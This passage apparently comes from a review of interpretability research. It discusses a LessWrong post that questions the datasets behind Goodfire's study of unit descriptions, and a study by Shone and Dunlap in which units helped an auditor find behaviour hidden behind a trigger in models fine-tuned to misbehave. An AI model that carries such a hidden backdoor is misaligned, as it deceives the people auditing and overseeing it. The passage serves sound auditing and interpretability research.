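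testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a broader objection on the forum LessWrong four days after Goodfire's study appeared. The post praises the work but asks which prompts and documents it used. Researchers want to interpret models partly in order to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post proposes tests on gibberish, under-trained tokens, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn within the prompt. It also suggests a simple standard, which is that an explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than just reading the prompt.

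The post has no replies from Goodfire or anyone else. OpenAI made a similar point about its own descriptions in 2023, when it warned that even high-scoring ones could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to produce them. Goodfire's third test partly answers the objection, because an agent that had merely summarised a corpus would have trouble writing text that activates a unit more strongly than anything in that corpus. But text written to fit a description can't show what else activates the unit, and those other triggers would be the source of the surprises that testingthewaters worries about.

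Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence from unusual models. They chose units by their top excerpts, automatic descriptions and lens lists, then compared these units in ordinary models and in versions that researchers had fine-tuned to behave badly, for example only when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. The units helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This comes closer to the standard testingthewaters proposes, because someone who reads a prompt without knowing the trigger would see nothing wrong with it.
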